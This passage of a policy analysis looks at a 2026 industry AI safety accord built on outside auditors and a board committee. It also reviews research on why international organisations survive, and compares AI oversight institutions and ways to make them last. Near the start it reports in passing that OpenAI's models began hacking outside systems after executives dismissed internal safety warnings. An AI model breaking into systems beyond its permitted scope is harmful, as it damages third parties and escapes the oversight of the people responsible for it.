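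| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31 |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31 |

Like the Paris Declaration, the accord covers models in training as well as released products. Through the board committee, an auditor can report to independent directors and bypass executives who don't want to hear safety warnings. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings from inside the company months before its models began hacking outside systems.

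But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The task force gives the accord some political weight. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Ferguson is one of three vice chairs. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force began work in October by telling companies to report incidents. Those reports could make the planned incident channel with China more useful.

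Ferguson heads the FTC, one of the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law, and helps run a task force overseeing an accord under which competitors meet to set standards. His dual role makes an FTC case against those meetings unlikely for now, but it doesn't protect the companies from private lawsuits or from a future FTC chairman who views the meetings differently.

### Would outside auditors outlast the worry?

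Auditors could help keep safety work going after executives lose interest. They earn fees from the work, so they have a reason to defend it, as Walt would expect of any group with a stake in an alliance. They also leave a written record, so a warning that directors ignore could later be quoted in court. Legal risk may have discouraged OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's models, but once an audit has begun, that risk gives directors a reason to heed it.

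An auditor also avoids some of the problems of mutual testing, because one firm could examine several developers by the same method without giving any of them a rival's secrets. If it published comparable results, each company could see whether its competitors were being careful. In a small part of Han and colleagues' race model, that knowledge alone might keep everyone safe. However, none of the December deadlines requires a company to publish its results or show them to the others, and if six companies each hire an auditor but keep the reports private, they are not really cooperating.

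The accord leaves auditors in a weak position. Each company hires its own, and the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The January deadline is for "internal" standards, so an auditor might only confirm that a company follows rules it wrote for itself, and a company with lax rules could pass. A company that dislikes the result can hire a different auditor the next year or stop hiring one.

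Financial auditing shows that legal requirements can make the practice last. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed laws requiring American companies with publicly traded shares to have their accounts audited, and the requirement has held since the 1930s, in good times and bad. But those laws did not keep auditors independent. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a body to inspect the auditors of public companies, restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors.

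The accord has the independent directors but lacks the law, the inspectors, and anything like the insurer and regulator that gave INPO's grades their force. If executives stop worrying, the audits will probably continue for a while, because a company that dropped its auditor would have to explain why to customers and investors. But it could keep the auditor and weaken the audit by allowing less time, denying access to unreleased models and seeking a gentler report. Nobody outside would notice unless the company had published what the auditor was supposed to examine. The six companies are choosing their auditors this month, while the incidents are still fresh, and the terms of the contracts will matter more than the signing deadline.

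## Which organisations last, and how the AI institutions compare

Whether outside audits of AI companies last will depend partly on how the companies design them. Political scientists have tested how much design matters to the survival of intergovernmental organisations. Of 561 founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 had ceased to exist by 2015. Organisations with large staffs and technical work have lasted best, though many survivors do very little. Among today's AI institutions, the EU's AI Office has the strongest legal basis. The US–China channel and the Paris Declaration have almost nothing to keep them going if interest fades.

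### How organisations end

The count comes from *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018), which includes only organisations that had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. In 61 cases, a successor with a different membership or mandate replaced the organisation, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. Members dissolved 58 organisations outright and merged 40 into others. Another 48 lapsed, meaning they showed no activity for more than ten years. Only four ended because a founding treaty expired, and a few left no clear record of how they ended.

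Almost half of these organisations therefore passed their work to another body. A change of name alone does not count as an ending, so NAAIMES still counts as the network that its ten members founded in 2024.

Organisations that ended lasted 23 years on average, and half of them lasted no more than 20. The risk of ending fell after about age 30 and levelled off at around age 50. The AI institutions are all less than four years old, so they are at the age when the risk is highest.

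Endings also cluster in certain decades. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organisations ended, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s. A later study, *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), finds that outside shocks such as wars are a leading immediate cause of such endings. Fading concern works more slowly than a war, so it would more probably produce an ending like those of the 48 organisations that lapsed, which needed no announcement.

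The type of work makes a large difference. The table converts the main results of the 2018 study into percentages, which show how each feature changes an organisation's risk of ending in a given year if its other measured features stay the same.

| Feature | Risk of ending in any way | Risk of ending with no successor or merger |
|---|---|---|
| Technical or scientific work, compared with economic work | 40% lower | 53% lower |
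| Social work such as health or education, compared with economic work | 27% lower (weak evidence) | 49% lower |
| Security work, compared with economic work | No clear difference | 79% higher |
| Ten more member states | 27% lower | 36% lower |

On these figures, a security organisation is nearly four times as likely as a technical one to end without anyone taking over its work. The First World War shows the same pattern on a small scale. Among 47 organisations that existed in 1914, two of the 19 technical ones ended during the war or the decade after it, compared with six of the ten economic ones and both security ones. The Universal Postal Union survived because countries still wanted their mail delivered, even when they disagreed about almost everything else.

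AI safety cooperation includes both technical and security work. A shared method for grading a model's answers is technical, and somebody will want it as long as companies buy AI. A hotline for warning a rival government about a runaway AI agent is closer to security.

The finding about membership is less secure than it looks because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used the last recorded number of members, and a failing organisation loses members before it ends. The League of Nations had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it dissolved. The study also reports that European organisations were seven times as likely to end as global ones, but in the same model restricted membership has a large effect in the opposite direction, and regional organisations restrict their membership almost by definition. The plain rates, which are easier to trust, show that 41% of regional organisations ended, compared with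 28% of global ones.

### Staff and flexibility clauses

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied the internal design of a sample of 150 organisations, including a few prominent ones added by hand, such as NATO and the UN. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had ended, successors had replaced 16, and other organisations had absorbed nine.

Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had a 77% to 89% lower risk of death than smaller ones, depending on the years covered. Only four large organisations in the sample died. The League of Nations ended after the Second World War, the Rhineland Commission after German rearmament, and COMECON, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, after the end of the Cold War. The fourth was a little-known computing body that lost out to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency.

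Part of this effect may come from how the researchers measured staff. They had exact numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had ended. Where they had no exact number, they classed an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy. A forgotten organisation with 60 employees could therefore have been classed as small, which would exaggerate the risk of having a small staff. It would take many such errors to account for a difference this large.

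The same study found no measurable benefit from flexibility. Debre and Dijkstra checked each founding treaty for four features:

- a right to withdraw
- a loosely worded mandate
- an amendment procedure or an end date
- majority voting

Organisations with more of these features did not last longer, but the estimate is imprecise. For the period since 1945, it is compatible with anything from a 60% cut in the risk of an organisation ending to a tripling of that risk. Most treaties also contain similar clauses, so there was little variation to study.

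Even so, the result seems to conflict with Wallander's argument that NATO survived because it could adapt. But a clause that permits change, which almost any treaty has in some form, doesn't give members the capacity to change. For that they need people who can work out what a new task requires, and a way to reach a decision. NATO had a headquarters that could run an operation in Bosnia, while NIH at first had no procedure for revising its guidelines on recombinant DNA.

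Debre and Dijkstra's examples fit this reading. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, its staff lobbied other governments to pay more. Staff at the International Monetary Fund, which many had thought obsolete before the 2008 financial crisis, found it new work afterwards. By contrast, the Wassenaar Arrangement has a staff of 13 and a procedure for changing its control lists, but Russia can block additions.

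Majority voting, which makes it harder for a single member to block a decision, was the only kind of flexibility that showed an effect. Organisations that used it were more likely to die in their first decade and less likely to die after that. The evidence is thin, since only 12 organisations with majority voting died, but it supports the distinction between permission and capacity.

Organisations whose members had built complex institutions with real powers, such as ways to settle disputes, were about 80% less likely to be replaced by a successor. A large staff did not protect organisations from replacement. This durability is reassuring if an organisation works well, but members may be stuck with one that works badly.

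### Survivors that do very little

All these figures treat an organisation as either alive or dead. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined what international economic organisations had done since 1950. An organisation counted as alive only if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its goals. About 52% were alive, 10% were dead, and 38% were what Gray calls zombies, which keep an office open and hold meetings but achieve little. Zombies correspond roughly to empty shells.

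About two in five of the organisations that still existed were zombies. If AI institutions turn out like economic ones, a body's survival past its tenth year will be weak evidence that it works.

Many zombie organisations change their names to try to revive themselves. Central American governments have given their efforts at economic integration three names, with few changes to membership or goals. Other zombies find a new purpose. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade but later became one of Africa's most effective peacekeeping organisations, so its early trade record was a poor guide to its eventual value.

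Gray attributes the differences to the quality of an organisation's staff and their freedom to act. International organisations in unattractive places or with little autonomy lose the competition for capable people. Hiring is even harder for AI institutes because they compete with the companies they test. Chatham House notes that regulators can't hire enough technical staff to match the industry's expertise. An institute could keep its full headcount and still decline if its best testers left for a frontier developer and their replacements could not do the work.

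In a later policy brief, Gray suggests judging an organisation by comparing its meetings and activities with its own past. That works for NAAIMES, which has gone from publishing joint tests to publishing guidance. It works less well for an incident channel. Gray points out that members may set up a security organisation to lie dormant until they need it, and a channel may go unused simply because there was little to report that year. Test messages give better evidence, because they show whether anyone answers. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have exchanged them around the clock since the 1960s.

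### When members leave

Governments have left international organisations 488 times since 1914, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). They usually left to get something, and often came back.

International organisations usually survive when a member leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied 532 organisations and found that a withdrawal did not, on average, raise the risk of death. The departing state is often the one that disagreed most with the others, so the remaining members may find it easier to cooperate. In an earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, they reported that only 12 of the 130 organisations that died had lost a member beforehand, and that 40% of the states that left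 later rejoined.

The draft also concluded that an organisation was in more danger when a larger share of its members left. The published version found no strong link, so the share of members leaving is a weak basis for predictions.

Who leaves matters more. Losing a founding member raised an organisation's risk of dying, which the researchers attribute to a loss of leadership and legitimacy. Organisations that lost an economically powerful member were more likely to survive, apparently because the remaining members made reforms to win it back or cooperated more closely without it. But powerful states may also tend to belong to more durable organisations. In the draft, which looked at the largest economy in each region, only two organisations died after such a state left.

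The two findings have opposite implications for NAAIMES, because the United States is both a founding member and by far the richest. If the United States left, the network would still have the expertise to test models. But the strongest models belong to American companies, which would then have less reason to give foreign testers access. The World Health Organization can track diseases in most of the world without American help, but a network for testing AI has no comparable alternative to American cooperation.

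### Strong organisations or valued ones?

Governments give staff and money to organisations they care about, and would probably keep those organisations whatever their design. A large staff may therefore be a sign of an organisation's importance and do little to protect it. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem but do not take a side. They find that organisations with more staff are more likely to survive, but their data cannot establish that hiring more people would save an organisation governments do not care about.

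The same doubt applies to technical work. The postal union may have survived because countries needed it every day, and clever drafting could not reproduce that need. Older organisations may look more durable only because the weak ones have already dissolved.

Separating the two explanations would require organisations that differed in size for reasons unrelated to how much their members valued them. A sudden loss of money from one large donor comes closest. The refugee agency's staff helped it through such a loss, which suggests they had some influence of their own. But they succeeded because other governments were willing to pay, so those governments still valued the agency.

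This problem is acute for the British AI Security Institute. Ministers made it large because they were worried in 2023, so its size isn't evidence of how it would fare under ministers who weren't worried. But it went through one such period in 2025 and kept most of its work.

*Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations* gives another reason not to equate survival with usefulness. It found that organisations were more likely to survive when others did similar work for some of the same members, apparently because powerful states like to choose whichever forum suits them. The UN's scientific panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report cover many of the same topics. Both may last for that reason, even if governments mainly cite whichever one is more convenient.

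### The AI institutions compared

None of the main AI institutions would have been included in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the British and American institutes each belong to a single government. The US–China channel has only two parties. The UN panel was created by an existing organisation, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out bodies of that type, which earlier research found die more often. The statistics can therefore guide what to look for in the AI institutions, but they can't be used to estimate how long those institutions will last.

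| Institution | Legal basis | Own staff | Budget | End or renewal date | Work that is useful without alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Commission decision of 2024, with duties under the AI Act | More than 125 in 2025 | €1 billion for applying and enforcing the whole act, according to Chatham House | No end date. The Commission must evaluate it by August 2028 | Telling companies how to comply with the law |
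| British AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision, inside a government department | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | £100 million for its first two years | None, but it depends on government spending rounds | Testing for cyberattacks and criminal misuse |
| American CAISI | Commerce Department decision, inside NIST | NIST employees | Up to $10 million in 2024 | None, but Congress votes on funds each year | Standards, and comparing American and foreign models |
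| NAAIMES | Agreement among members, with no treaty | Members' own staff, with Britain coordinating | Members pay for their own work | None | Common testing methods |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution of 2025 | 40 outside experts, with UN support | No fixed sum in the resolution | Experts serve three-year terms | A yearly summary of the evidence |
| US–China channel | Announcement by two governments | None announced | None announced | None announced | Routine contact between officials |
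| Paris Declaration | Political declaration | None | None | None | Comparable tests, protection for whistleblowers |

The AI Office is in the strongest position. Companies that sell advanced models in the EU have to deal with it whether or not officials in Brussels feel threatened by AI, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. Abolishing the Office's duties would require the European Parliament and the member governments to change the law.

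They can also weaken the law without abolishing it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI while giving the AI Office more to do. If both happened, the office would grow even though some of the rules it serves would take effect later. Chatham House also points out that most companies show they comply by following a code of practice that is voluntary and open to political pressure.

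The British and American institutes have the skills, but ministers created them without legislation and could close either one. David Lewis, who studied American federal agencies, found that they were more likely to be abolished when their opponents gained power. CAISI survived such a change by taking on work that the new administration wanted. It may have to change its work again, in a different direction, after the next election.

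NAAIMES requires so little of its members that they have hardly any reason to end it. The greater danger is that it becomes a zombie that still holds meetings and publishes guides to tests that developers have already outgrown. The UN panel faces a similar risk for different reasons. Chatham House warns that the UN is cutting its spending and that texts needing broad agreement tend to contain only what the least willing members will accept. The panel's experts write their own summary, which should help, but governments can ignore it.

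The channel and the declaration exist mainly as text. The channel is fairly easy to fix. Once each government has named an office, the two can test the line on a schedule and have officials practise on invented incidents. Staff who spoke every month would have a reason to keep the arrangement alive, as the American and Soviet navies did. The declaration has no such office, so its signatories would need to attach its promises to an existing body. They have already suggested NAAIMES for part of the work.

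### Funding fixed for years

Several proposals would have governments use a period of alarm to settle matters they would neglect later. The simplest is to fund an institution for longer than the alarm is likely to last. Britain's Labour Party promised ten-year budgets for key research institutions in its 2024 manifesto. A ten-year budget for the AI Security Institute would span at least two general elections and let it offer testers long-term jobs instead of short contracts. The EU already sets its budget for seven years at a time, though the current period ends in 2027.

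Legal status also helps an institution last, because closing it then takes a public vote. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would put the British institute on a statutory footing. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced a bill that year to write the American institute into law, but it did not pass before that Congress ended.

A determined government can override both budgets and laws. The nineteenth-century commission that managed shipping on the Danube had more independence because it collected fees from ships, kept its own treasury and could borrow money. It survived the First World War, when most European organisations did not, although the winning countries expelled the losing ones. But it did not outlast the 1930s, when the great powers no longer wanted to share the river. A levy on AI developers could give testers a similar income, but it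 would also make them depend on the industry's growth, which would be awkward when they need to recommend delay.

### Duties triggered by measured capabilities

Another approach is to agree now on what must happen if a model reaches a certain level of capability. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed rules that tighten automatically when AI passes set milestones, and relax if progress slows. Holden Karnofsky, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), applied the idea to particular dangers. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help.

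Sceptics and worriers can both sign such a rule, which makes it attractive. A government that thinks such models are decades away gives up nothing by agreeing to act if one appears. If one does appear, the governments that signed already have a duty to act and don't have to rebuild a coalition.

The AI Act contains a crude version. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the Commission and meet stricter requirements. Calculations are easy to count but only a proxy for what a model can do. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better training methods could allow a developer to build a dangerous model with fewer calculations than the threshold.

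Measuring capabilities directly avoids this problem, but the results can be ambiguous. Unclear test results were one of Anthropic's reasons for loosening its policy in February. A duty that depends on an ambiguous test will fail when somebody has a commercial reason to dispute the result. The trigger is therefore only as reliable as the testers, who need pay and access even in years when nothing has triggered it.

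### Scheduled reviews and the danger of lock-in

Governments can also agree in advance when to reconsider a rule. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who studies treaty design, argues that states are less likely to break agreements that allow for uncertainty. Debre and Dijkstra's result is some evidence against this, but they grouped end dates with amendment procedures and did not test regular reviews separately. Regular reviews commit members to meet on set dates, whereas an amendment clause lets them change a treaty whenever they choose.

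How long an agreement lasts depends heavily on what happens when its members meet but disagree. New START ended when its term ran out, whereas the Incidents at Sea Agreement renews itself unless somebody objects. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it an initial term of 25 years from 1970, then extended it indefinitely in 1995 and kept their reviews every five years.

The main objection to all these designs is that a durable institution preserves the mistakes people make when they are frightened. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in 1999 that international organisations often keep producing harmful results without anyone dismantling them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni disputes that organisations rarely die, but Debre and Dijkstra's results give the objection some support, since members seldom replace the most institutionalised ones. A rule from 2026 might require expensive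 tests for a danger that researchers have since solved, or fail to cover one that nobody had thought of. Established companies might defend the rule because newcomers could not afford to comply.

This is a good reason to fix some commitments for longer than others. Staff, funding and access to models are useful under almost any view of the danger, because even people who think the risk is exaggerated need someone competent to show it. The thresholds and required safeguards are much more likely to be wrong, so members should expect to revise them often. They could give the testers a ten-year budget and review the thresholds every year. A government could still decide to quit, but it would be harder for it to let the work lapse and use flexibility as an excuse.
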